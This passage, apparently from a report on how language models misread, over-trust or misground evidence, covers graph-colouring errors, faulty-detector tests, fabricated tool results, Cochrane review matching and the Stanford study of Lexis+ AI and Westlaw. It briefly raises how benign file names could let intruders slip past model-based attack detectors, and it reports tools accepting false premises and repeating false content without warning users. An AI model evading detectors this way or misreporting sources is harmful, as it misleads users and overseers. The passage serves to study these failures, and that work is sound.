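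The prompt listed every connection. In one version the points had numbers, and in another they were people at a party who didn't want to wear the same colour shirt as a friend. A single extra connection can change the answer. Suppose Alice is friends with Bob, Bob is friends with Carol, and there are two shirt colours. Alice and Carol can wear red and Bob blue. If a model adds a friendship between Alice and Carol, it will wrongly conclude that the task is impossible.

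The main test used 500 graphs with eight points and four colours, and each model attempted each graph five times in both versions. Nearly every model erred mostly by calling solvable graphs impossible. Heyman and Zylberberg searched the reasoning and explanations behind these answers for connections the prompt hadn't listed. They then checked whether "impossible" would have been right if the extra connections had existed.

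| Model and version | Wrong "impossible" answers | Would have been right with the extra connections |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, numbers | 39 | 33 (85%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, friends | 16 | 15 (94%) |
| Grok 3 Mini Beta at low effort, numbers | 143 | 17 (12%) |

The other models fell between these extremes. The search probably missed some extra connections, so the true shares may be higher. The best models rarely made these errors. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini made none in the numbered version and two in 2,500 attempts in the version with friends.

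A model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg also tested the cause of the errors without relying on that reasoning. The models had most often added a connection between the last two points (6 and 7, or George and Heather). Heyman and Zylberberg therefore built solvable graphs that lacked this connection and would become unsolvable with it. They compared these with randomly chosen solvable graphs that had the same numbers of connections. Almost every model made more errors on the targeted graphs, which is good evidence that the added connections caused wrong answers.

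An extra connection is a fabrication under the first check in the warehouse scheme, because the model attributes to the prompt a detail that isn't there. But the people it connects are real: the prompt names George and Heather and lists friendships for both, and the model wrongly joins the two. An earlier study, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), likewise found that when GPT-4 checked other colourings, it often claimed connections that didn't exist but never made up a new point.

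The pattern of errors also suggests confusion more than free invention. The added connections clustered at the end of the list. Because the graphs were random, a model adding connections at random would have spread them evenly. When Heyman and Zylberberg used twelve points, the most common addition became the connection between points 10 and 11. They suggest that models confuse high-numbered points more easily. Or the model may be completing a familiar sequence, since the prompt lists connections in numerical order and 6–7 would come last.

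The label also depends on which text a grader reads. The final answer, "Impossible", contains no invented evidence and looks like a faulty conclusion. The invention appears only in the reasoning, which some developers hide.

The older distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors applies more clearly here than usual. A list of a graph's connections is complete by definition, unlike an ordinary file, so a model that adds an unlisted connection contradicts the prompt, and the error is intrinsic.

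### Knowing both facts and choosing wrongly

A model might also fall back on a familiar association because it lacks the fact that would correct it. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit both, then adds a fact that rules one out. In their example, the model must choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, given that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model that reacts to "special relativity" and ignores the "not" will choose Einstein.

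The main version supplies no documents, so the model must rely on what it learned in training. Hu and colleagues also asked about the two deciding facts separately to find out whether the model knew them.

| Model and setting | Wrong choices | Wrong choices when it knew both facts | Share of errors made while knowing both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 3.2% | 2.6% | 80% |
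| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 19.0% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55% |

Across all eight settings, models made between 36% and 80% of their errors while knowing both facts. The last column can be misleading because the share depends partly on how often a model knew both facts. Gemini has the highest share because it knew both for 98% of the questions, so nearly all its answers, right or wrong, fall into that group. Its error rate was about ten times higher when it lacked at least one of the facts. Missing knowledge therefore matters a great deal, but it can't explain all the errors.

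Hu and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation based on how often associations occur in training. In simplified form, it compares the chances of the familiar wrong answer and the right one:

P(wrong) / P(right) ≳ (π_wrong / π_right) × (c_wrong / c_right)

Here π is how common each association was in the training text, and c is how strongly it leads to its answer. If the wrong association was much more common, the formula predicts that the model will follow it. But the derivation assumes that once the prompt has named the two candidates, the rest of the prompt doesn't change their relative chances, which is largely the failure it is supposed to explain. The researchers also couldn't measure the frequencies, because the training texts are secret.

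Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a simple preference for famous names doesn't fit the results either. Hu and colleagues conclude that the cause must be a more specific association, such as one between a person and a prize.

The control condition is more informative for someone working from a fixed file. Including short, relevant profiles of both scientists in the prompt nearly eliminated this problem. No errors occurred in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.4%.

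In a second test, models still sometimes failed to use the deciding condition, though all 500 everyday questions stated it in the prompt. In one, payroll scans receipts, the toll agency needs the original for a refund, and the model is asked what to submit to payroll. A copy will do, but one model chose the original. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

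### Changing the cue and keeping the evidence

To tell whether a model relied on a familiar pattern or simply misread the text, a tester can change the surface cue, leave the evidence that settles the question unchanged, and compare the answers.

If a model blames the smashed window in the warehouse case, the owner can test why by editing the text. The edit replaces the window with a ventilation grille that someone removed in January and leaves Lena Moss's sentence about the intact boards unchanged. If the model stops blaming the opening, it was probably relying on the familiar story of a thief at a broken window. If it says the thief came in through the grille opening, it probably misunderstood the sentence about the boards.

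The reverse edit keeps the smashed window but has the boards lying on the ground on Wednesday morning, which makes it reasonable to suspect the window. If a model blames the window with equal confidence in both versions, it isn't using the evidence about the boards.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the planted errors, applied both edits to a question that became popular online in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash.

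First, the researchers varied only the distance, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Driving is always the right answer, so distance shouldn't matter. But six of seven open-weight models preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh preferred driving at every distance, but its preference also grew with distance, much as it did when the question was about going to a coffee shop.

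Next, they built 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk. A model's score is the share of cases where it respects a requirement that applies, minus the share where it acts on one that doesn't.

| | Respects the requirement when it applies | Applies it when it is absent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
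| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in the first column, but some of its correct answers may come from a habit of choosing the cautious option. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only scenarios on which most raters agreed. These questions also test common sense, since the prompt doesn't include the fact that the car must be at the car wash. In a test on a fixed file, the documents would need to contain the deciding fact.

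Computer code meets that condition, because a program's instructions determine what it does, whatever names the programmer chose. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in programs with neutral labels such as "var0", or with names from an unrelated program, without changing what the programs did. Models generally did worse with neutral names and worse still with misleading ones. Their descriptions of a program often drifted towards what the misleading names suggested, which ordinary misreading wouldn't explain. The large models in the study, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, are old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

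The cue can also come from outside the evidence. In an example from *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), a model checked the same code twice for security flaws. It found the flaw when the prompt said a junior developer had written the code, but missed it when the prompt named a principal security engineer as the author.

A model can be right to change its answer when a cue changes, because the cue may also be evidence. A file's name is a clue to its likely purpose, so a model can reasonably be somewhat less suspicious of the file after it is renamed. A tester should also run both versions several times to rule out chance.

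This test would suit the 19 shared false alarms. A tester could give "DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat" a neutral name, without changing any recorded action, and see whether the alarm disappears. The tester should also give harmless-sounding names to the files in the real attacks. If the models then miss those attacks, an intruder could avoid detection just by choosing such names.

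## Trusting evidence that should be doubted: faulty tools, testimony and weak studies

The entries in the attack logs were accurate, but the models read too much into the file names. Evidence can also be wrong. Tools malfunction, witnesses lie, and small studies report effects that larger ones don't find. A model that repeats such evidence accurately may give a false answer without misreading anything.

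A faithfulness check can't catch this error, because it only compares the answer with the source, and the two agree. In the warehouse case, even a check that included the technician's note as well as the door log would find no contradiction, since the note establishes only that the badge reader sometimes records the wrong badge. Catching the error would require assessing whether the log is reliable.

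Some researchers count this error as invention. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents with deliberately faulty tools and traced "fabrication" to agents accepting faulty data when they first saw it. Under the warehouse scheme this is over-trust, because the agent took its figure from a tool rather than making it up.

### Four detectors, some of them wrong

Companies have begun to use language models to sort security alerts. The models rarely see the raw network traffic and rely instead on the verdicts of several detection programs. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Zhang (2026) tested what happens when some of those verdicts are wrong.

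Each test item recorded one network connection, either normal traffic or one of five kinds of attack. Four detectors classified it. The model received a table of their verdicts, their stated confidence and a short description of each detector, then gave its own verdict or abstained.

Zhang corrupted one, two or three of the detectors so that they all gave the same wrong verdict. The corrupted detectors labelled attacks as normal traffic and normal traffic as a randomly chosen attack. They reported the same confidence as when they were right, so the confidence column did not reveal the fault.

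The table shows accuracy, counting abstentions as errors. The ranges cover two conditions, one where the same detectors stayed corrupted and one where the corrupted detectors varied from record to record.

| Corrupted detectors | Qwen2.5-7B alone | Vote weighted by each detector's past reliability | Qwen with an independent check, full version | Qwen with an independent check, lean version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
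| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 64–72% | 98% | 91–100% | 100% |
| 2 | 29–34% | 53–55% | 77–87% | 91–92% |
| 3 | 7–8% | 7% | 55–78% | 87–88% |

Not all the errors in the second column are over-trust. With one corrupted detector, Qwen adopted the wrong verdict in only 2% of cases. Most of its other errors were abstentions, which showed too much doubt, since the other three detectors agreed and were right. With three corrupted detectors, Qwen adopted the wrong verdict about half the time, and the weighted vote did no better. Qwen had little reason to reject that verdict, because three of the four detectors agreed on it and hardly anything in the prompt indicated that they were wrong.

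The models' explanations suggest that they mostly counted tools. When a model without the independent check adopted a corrupted verdict, 95% of its explanations cited how many tools agreed. When it abstained on corrupted evidence, 94% cited the conflict between them. Counting is reasonable if the tools fail independently, but not if one fault or intruder affects several of them.

Zhang then added evidence that the corrupted detectors couldn't influence. A nearest-neighbour check compares the raw measurements of a connection with known examples of each type of traffic:

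score for a type = distance to the nearest example of any other type / distance to the nearest example of this type

A score above 1 means the connection is closer to this type than to any other. Suppose it lies 2 units from the nearest known attack of one type, 6 from the nearest normal traffic, and farther from everything else. That attack type scores 6/2 = 3, and normal traffic scores 2/6, or about 0.33.

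With the full version of this system, the two main models, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, still adopted the corrupted verdict in 307 cases. The check favoured the right type in all 307, but 88% of the explanations cited it as support for the wrong one. For example, one explanation described the check as favouring normal traffic when it favoured a DDoS attack, which floods a server with requests.

These are semantic misreadings under the warehouse scheme, because the model reported the check incorrectly before any question of trust arose. The models may also have sided with the majority first and then described the check to fit. Zhang later rewrote the prompt to give the result as a plain verdict, such as "supports DoS", and made the model restate it before answering. The models then adopted a corrupted verdict only twice. Both times, Llama restated the check correctly but overruled it because two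 tools agreed with high confidence, which is clearly over-trust. Zhang designed this prompt after seeing the failures, so the near-perfect result needs confirming on new data.

### Why removing components helped

The lean version did better because it left out two components of the full version. The first weighted the detectors by estimated reliability, which the system updated based on how well they agreed. Two detectors with the same persistent fault agree perfectly, so the system rated them as highly reliable.

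The weighting also determined which verdicts the check tested. With two persistently corrupted detectors, only 58% of the records reached the model for a closer look, and the true type was among the two candidates in 60% of those. When all detectors had equal weight, every record reached the model, and the true type was among the candidates in 99.5% of them.

The second component was a list of the measurements that had most influenced one of the detectors. These measurements distinguish an attack from normal traffic but rarely from another attack. The list apparently interfered with Qwen's use of the check, since removing only the list raised accuracy from 77% to 96% in the same condition. Removing only the check lowered accuracy to 42%.

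A pilot test had a similar result. When Zhang showed the model a single probability that combined the detectors' verdicts, the model followed a corrupted majority almost every time. The probability came from the same corrupted tools, though it looked like further evidence. An investigator can make the same mistake by counting a report and its summary as two sources.

The check was always right in the main tests, so using it alone would have given 100% accuracy. Zhang therefore also tried it with 5% to 30% of its examples mislabelled. With at most one corrupted detector, Qwen nearly always followed the check when it was wrong, even when four correct detectors contradicted it. An independent check helps, then, only if somebody has measured how often it is right.

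### Larger models and silent faults

The models in Zhang's study had at most 14 billion parameters, but much stronger models also pass on false tool results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with a web search, a code-running tool and a second model that summarised documents. They replaced correct content in the results with plausible falsehoods, such as the name of a former German chancellor in place of the current one.

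On average, the models repeated the false content in 68.0% of cases with web search, 40.1% with summaries and 35.5% with code. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, which the researchers tested only on search, did so about half the time.

Some of this trust is reasonable because training ends at a fixed date, so a model should usually prefer a search result about who holds an office now. But all 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, and several still answered "Albert II" when given the altered results. The four leading models also changed between 33% and 40% of the answers they had got right without searching.

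When two Qwen reasoning models passed on a false calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and the correct value in 64% to 73%. Yet across the search and code tasks, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content warned the user, so someone who sees only the answer will rarely learn of a conflict mentioned in the reasoning.

Trust in calculations also depended heavily on where they came from. Six models adopted a wrong calculation in 40.2% of cases when a tool returned it, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied it and 3.8% when it appeared as background text. They adopted wrong facts from a search in 75% to 83% of cases, regardless of which of these three ways the facts were presented. Documents in a closed file are probably more like the search results, since a model can't redo a witness statement as it can a calculation.

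Models notice a tool's fault much more often when the tool reports an error. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on tasks where a tool either gave an explicit error or returned a plausible wrong value. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. The second figure overstates how well agents detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no introduced fault.

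The warehouse badge reader has this second, silent kind of fault. Reasoning models detected problems 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. In a smaller test on one pair of models, an instruction to check each result made no difference.

More capable models are not necessarily more sceptical. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted less false content, but *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found that stronger models deferred more completely to a separate neural network that classified items for them. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), an agent given persistently misleading tool results could perform worse than one given none.

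A model can over-trust even a tool that works correctly, by assuming it checks more than it does. In one *AgentAbstain* case, Gemini 3 Flash ran a verification tool that doesn't assess whether someone could have been in the recorded places at the recorded times. The model then concluded that the timestamps "have been verified and are in full alignment".

### Witnesses who may be lying

Testimony is harder to check than a detector, because a witness has no measured error rate. One way to test a statement is to look for physical evidence that contradicts it. *TurnaboutLLM* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2025) uses 306 problems of this kind from the detective video games *Ace Attorney* and *Danganronpa*. The problems describe the characters and give, on average, about 21 items of evidence and six statements. The model must name a statement and the item that contradicts it. In one example, the victim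 died from a single blow, but according to one statement, someone hit her twice.

DeepSeek-R1 did best of the twelve models, with 45.72% correct. In a typical problem with one answer, a random choice of statement and evidence would be right less than 1% of the time. When the researchers removed all the descriptions and left only the names, four models still averaged about 15%, apparently by guessing from them, so memory of the games seems to explain little of the result. The twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

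Adding the whole story so far, about 44,000 words on average, improved the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 by about 15% but made smaller models less accurate. Wrong answers also tended to follow longer reasoning than right ones, probably because harder problems lead to both longer reasoning and more errors.

These scores don't measure over-trust directly. The task includes a warning that one of the statements conflicts with the evidence, so a model that fails may have been unable to find the conflict. A real file has no such warning, so a model that would find the false statement when asked may never look for it.

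Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire*, come closer to isolating misplaced belief. In their puzzles, every character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The model must work out who is which from statements such as these:

- Greeny: "Pinky is a knave."
- Bluey: "I am a knight."
- Pinky: "Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a knave."

If Pinky were telling the truth, Greeny would be a knight, and Greeny's statement would make Pinky a knave. That is a contradiction, so Pinky is lying. Greeny is therefore a knight, and since Pinky's statement is false, Bluey is a knight too.

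One of the study's six categories of error is assuming that statements are true. This is an unusually clear form of over-trust, because the puzzle states that characters may lie. When given four worked examples, the strongest model in the study, Llama 3 70B, erred mostly in a different way, by failing to work out what follows if a statement is false. The smaller Llama 3 8B made a wider range of errors and often misunderstood the idea of lying.

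With three characters, random guessing identifies everyone correctly about 13% of the time. Llama 3 70B managed 29% to 32% without examples and reached 60% on one set of puzzles with eight worked examples. The models are now very old, so the categories are more useful than the percentages. They separate two skills that the warehouse owner would also need, since a model may recognise that the badge number could be wrong and still fail to ask who else could have opened the door.

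### Weak and conflicting studies

In medicine, evidence is more often weak than dishonest. A trial may be too small to settle a question, or the people assessing patients may know which treatment each patient received. In a systematic review, researchers collect the relevant studies and judge what they show together.

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, drew 284 questions from the conclusions of 100 systematic reviews published by Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses evidence on health care. Each question asks how one treatment compares with another on a given outcome. The model receives the studies behind the conclusion, in full or as abstracts, and answers "higher", "lower", "no difference", "insufficient data" or "uncertain effect".

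Of the 25 models tested, DeepSeek V3 did best with 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. Three clinicians who spent about ten minutes on each question averaged 72%, but they answered only 20 questions each, so the gap between them and the models is uncertain.

Models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", which they tended not to choose. They were also more accurate when the reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain. One question drew on two studies that compared early and delayed HIV treatment. One study found no significant difference in the risk of a dangerous immune reaction, and the other found a higher risk with early treatment. A model answered "higher". The reviewers called the effect uncertain because there were very few cases, the diagnosis is subjective, and the assessors knew which treatment the patients had received.

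The model reported both studies correctly, so its error was over-trust, not misreading. Models made a similar error with accident investigations when they settled on a cause that the official report had left open.

Other errors in the test have little to do with scepticism. In another question, three trials compared two ways for untrained bystanders to give CPR, and none found a significant difference in survival. A model answered "no difference", but when the reviewers combined the three results, survival was better with continuous chest compressions. To answer correctly, the model needed to combine the results too.

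Models can also doubt too much. DeepSeek V3 called the effect of a heart procedure on strokes uncertain. None of the three trials found a significant benefit in its main analysis, and the reviewers concluded that there was no difference, but the model gave too much weight to secondary analyses in one of the trials.

Conflict between studies seems to make the task much harder. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study, taken alone, supported the reviewers' conclusion, and 41% of the time when none did. But this comparison is partly circular because DeepSeek V3 also classified which conclusion each study supported, so a study it misread could be counted as conflicting with the right answer.

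Asking for scepticism didn't solve the problem. Polzak and colleagues prompted the models to summarise each study's design and grade its evidence before answering. Accuracy still depended on how certain the evidence was, and DeepSeek V3's overall accuracy fell by nearly 20%.

The grades that models give to evidence may not be reliable. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open-weight models to grade the evidence behind short medical claims on a four-level scale. The models' stated grades were no better than chance.

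A simple statistical method could partly recover the right grades from the models' internal activity, scoring 71.8 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But the method relied largely on the wording of the claims and didn't work across medical topics, so its score is weak evidence that the models understood how well each claim was supported. The models also saw only the claims, not the studies behind them, and might grade full studies better.

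### Using only the documents while doubting them

Sometimes nothing in the prompt gives a model reason to doubt the evidence. In *The Facade of Truth* (January 2026), Wan, Wu and colleagues asked seven models to rate their belief in false claims from 1 to 5. Adding persuasive false evidence raised the ratings by 93.0% on average and made the models much less accurate at recognising the claims as false. On the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 to 3.91. Experts judged 89.5% of the false evidence credible, so many people would probably have believed it too.

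Whether these models made a mistake depends on what the user wants. If the user asks whether a claim is true, accepting false evidence produces a wrong answer. But if the user tells the model to use only the supplied documents, the correct answer is that the documents support the claim. People give that instruction to stop models from inventing things, but it also seems to forbid the model from using outside knowledge to recognise a false document.

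A model can follow the instruction and still doubt a document, because the instruction only restricts where the answer comes from. The technician's note about the badge reader is in the warehouse file, so a model can doubt the door log without any outside facts. The answer "The log records badge 17 at 02:14, but the reader sometimes records the wrong number" is faithful to both documents. A model that leaves out the second half follows the instruction less well, because it ignores part of the file.

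Deciding what the model should do is harder when the reason for doubt comes from outside the file. The model should usually be allowed to use general knowledge about how evidence can go wrong. For example, a trial report may state that the assessors knew which treatment each participant had received without explaining that this can bias the results. A reviewer who ignored the problem would be doing a poor job.

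A model should not, however, use outside facts about the case to silently correct the evidence. If it believes a date in a witness statement is wrong, its answer should keep that date. The model can note its doubt separately and make clear that the doubt comes from outside the file. The reader can then check the date, which a silent correction would hide.

When a model can give only one answer, such as a single value in a database, what it should do depends on what the answer is for. If the answer is for a record of what the documents contain, the model should give the one in the document. If it is for a decision about the world, such as whether a patient can safely take a drug, the model should withhold the answer when it has good reason to think the document is wrong.

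Telling models to doubt the evidence can help, but so far the effect has been modest. Yang and colleagues tested three such instructions on six models and measured both the benefits and the drawbacks.

| Added instruction | Accuracy with correct search results | False search results adopted | Accuracy with correct summaries | False summaries adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% | 68.1% | 39.0% |
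| Compare results with your own knowledge | 90.9% | 67.6% | 63.7% | 29.3% |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 94.2% | 70.0% | 69.9% | 35.2% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 93.3% | 72.0% | 66.4% | 38.0% |

Comparing results with prior knowledge reduced over-trust the most, but it also made models reject some correct results. It is the worst of the three instructions for a closed file, because it can lead the model to replace the documents with what it remembers. Verification had almost no downside, and the equivalent in a closed file is to look for other documents on the same point. The table may understate the benefit of the last instruction, because an answer can repeat a false result and still warn the user about it.

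A test of over-trust should therefore specify what the model is supposed to do. It needs at least four things:

1. **The purpose.** "What does the door log record?" and "Who opened the door?" have different right answers, even with the same file.
2. **The permitted reasons for doubt.** The instructions should state whether the model may use only other documents, general knowledge as well, or outside facts about the case.
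3. **A reason to doubt that the model can find.** If three of four tools agree on a wrong answer and nothing in the prompt casts doubt on them, following them isn't clearly a mistake.
4. **Room to express doubt.** If the model can return only a name or a number, the test can't distinguish blind trust from a doubt that the model had no way to report.

The test also needs cases with sound evidence, because otherwise a model could pass by doubting everything. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), a study of tax problems, considers both accuracy on sound cases and the ability to catch contradictions. In the warehouse file, a tester could replace the technician's note with one confirming that the badge reader passed its inspection on Monday. A good answer would treat the badge number as doubtful with the original note and reliable with the new one. Even with the new note, the log would not prove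 who was carrying the badge.

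## Legal research tools sold as free of hallucination

Like the warehouse file, a legal database contains documents that cast doubt on other documents. Courts overrule earlier decisions, and a rule that binds judges in one state may not bind those in another. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. Between October 2023 and January 2024, both companies launched research assistants that connect language models to their legal databases, and advertised this connection as protection against hallucination.

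### What the vendors promised

LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from its assistant, Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters wrote, "We avoid [hallucinations] by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, said its assistant "does not make up facts". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2025) quotes all three statements and notes that none of the companies had published clear evidence for them.

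The promises were narrower than they sound. Mike Dahn, the head of product management for Westlaw, said in a 2024 podcast that giving a model the right legal sources "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". In the fuller quotation in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), Dahn explains that the company didn't often see "a made-up case name or a made-up statute". The word "linked" similarly limits the LexisNexis promise. The company says this means that a user can click through to the source, and that a missing link means it couldn't validate the citation. LexisNexis therefore promises that a source exists, but not that it supports the sentence that cites it.

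### A test with 202 questions

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, prepared 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't choose questions based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, some from practice bar exams. Another 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 rested on a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels.

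The researchers tested Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, which searches Thomson Reuters's practice guides, in March and April 2024. They added Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May. For comparison, they also asked GPT-4, which had no database to search. They scored every answer by hand. A second scorer checked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original label 85.4% of the time. (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77 out of 1.)

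An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and cited suitable sources. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer, didn't address the question or gave no source. It counted as a hallucination if it contained any false statement or cited a source that didn't support the answer.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
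| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it so rarely gave a usable answer. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 across all the questions. But the direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

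Westlaw's higher rate is partly due to its longer answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained even one false statement.

### Wrong answers and misgrounded answers

Magesh and colleagues divide hallucinations into two kinds. An incorrect answer gets the law or the facts wrong. A misgrounded answer is correct, but the source it cites doesn't support it. In their example, an answer rightly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

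The headline rates combine the two kinds. Even separate figures would not show how often the tools misused real cases, because the researchers checked the sources of correct answers only. In one response, Westlaw's tool wrote that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money, citing *Robers v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held the opposite. The tool misused a real case, but the answer counts as incorrect rather than misgrounded.

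Magesh and colleagues list 20 hallucinations from the three tools, and none cites an invented case, though they describe a few as fabrications. In the clearest of these, Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist, although the content seems to come from a 1996 court decision that the search had found. In another, it reported that a court had found a law unconstitutional, when the court had rejected that argument. A reader can trace the second error to a passage in the decision, so it is a misreading by the test applied earlier to clinical notes. The researchers chose the 20 to illustrate kinds of error, so the examples don't show how common each kind was. Magesh and colleagues also mention a report that in 2024, Lexis+ AI cited cases dated 2025, so its citations may not all have been real.

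### Why the tools went wrong

The researchers compared each hallucinated answer with the list of documents the tool had retrieved and assigned one or more likely causes.

| Cause | What happened | Closest error in the warehouse scheme | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retrieval | The search missed the most relevant sources | Missed evidence | 47% | 20% | 34% |
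| Inapplicable authority | The tool relied on a source for the wrong place, court or statute, or on an overruled case | Over-trust or semantic misreading | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | The tool misread a source or drew a wrong conclusion from it | Semantic misreading or overstatement | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | The tool accepted a false premise in the question | None | 6% | 0% | 3% |

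Several causes can combine in one answer. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named *Luther v. Locke*. The citation was real, which is all that LexisNexis had promised. The search probably found the case because the plaintiff's surname is Luther and the short court order uses the word "judge" nine times. The tool accepted the false premise and presented the case as Wilgarten's. It then referred to "Judge Ellis's decision", which suggests that Ellis wrote the opinion. Judge Brinkema wrote it, and Ellis had made only an earlier ruling in the dispute. The opinion wasn't notable either, since only one decision outside the dispute had cited it.

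Westlaw's most common problem was misreading. In one answer, its tool wrote that a court had recognised players' full rights over the digital content they made in the online game *Second Life*. The cited passage only reports an announcement by Linden, which ran the game and was the defendant in the case. The answer dropped the attribution, an error that also appeared in the newsroom test, and so presented one party's statement as a ruling.

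The causes given for the errors are informed guesses, because the researchers could see which documents a tool retrieved but not which passages reached the model. Some apparent reasoning errors may have occurred because the model never received the decisive paragraph.

Westlaw's design may also have hidden some errors. Its tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written the answer and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, lawyers would have no citation to check for the statements most likely to be wrong.

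### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected in *AI on Trial* that the researchers had tested Ask Practical Law AI on case law and statutes, which that tool wasn't built to search. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told LawNext that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool.

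The objection was reasonable. In one of the study's examples, Ask Practical Law AI was asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. She had joined the majority, but the tool didn't correct the mistake. A law firm's head of knowledge services put the same question to the Westlaw tool and got the right answer. But when Thomson Reuters gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, it hallucinated about twice as often as either of the other tools they tested.

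Dahn replied for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests had found about 90% accuracy, and that the study included types of question its customers rarely or never ask. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) contrasted this figure with the study's 42%. The two aren't directly comparable, because the 42% leaves out refusals and correct answers without sources, and Dahn doesn't explain how the company treated either. Magesh and colleagues answer that they wanted to know whether the databases had solved the problem of hallucination, not to estimate the error rate on everyday questions, which only the vendors could do. They add that hallucination rates were also high on general research questions, so unusual questions can't fully explain the errors.

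LexisNexis objected that its own data showed a much lower rate of hallucination, that the researchers had defined the term too broadly, and that it had released a better version in late April, after the test. Magesh and colleagues accept that their results don't cover the new version. They reject LexisNexis's narrower definition because, under it, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would be free of hallucination. LexisNexis also used the study in a marketing piece titled *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses at More Than Three Times the Rate of Thomson Reuters Product*.

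In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) later conceded part of the argument about definitions. He writes that "hallucination" often means only fabrication, and that customers worry at least as much about real cases that don't fit the question. But he considers a wrong reference in a correct answer a low risk, because a lawyer who reads the case will notice. Magesh and colleagues, however, think a misused real case may be more dangerous than an invented one, because it is harder to spot.

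Which of them is right depends on whether lawyers read the cases, and some don't. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### Newer products

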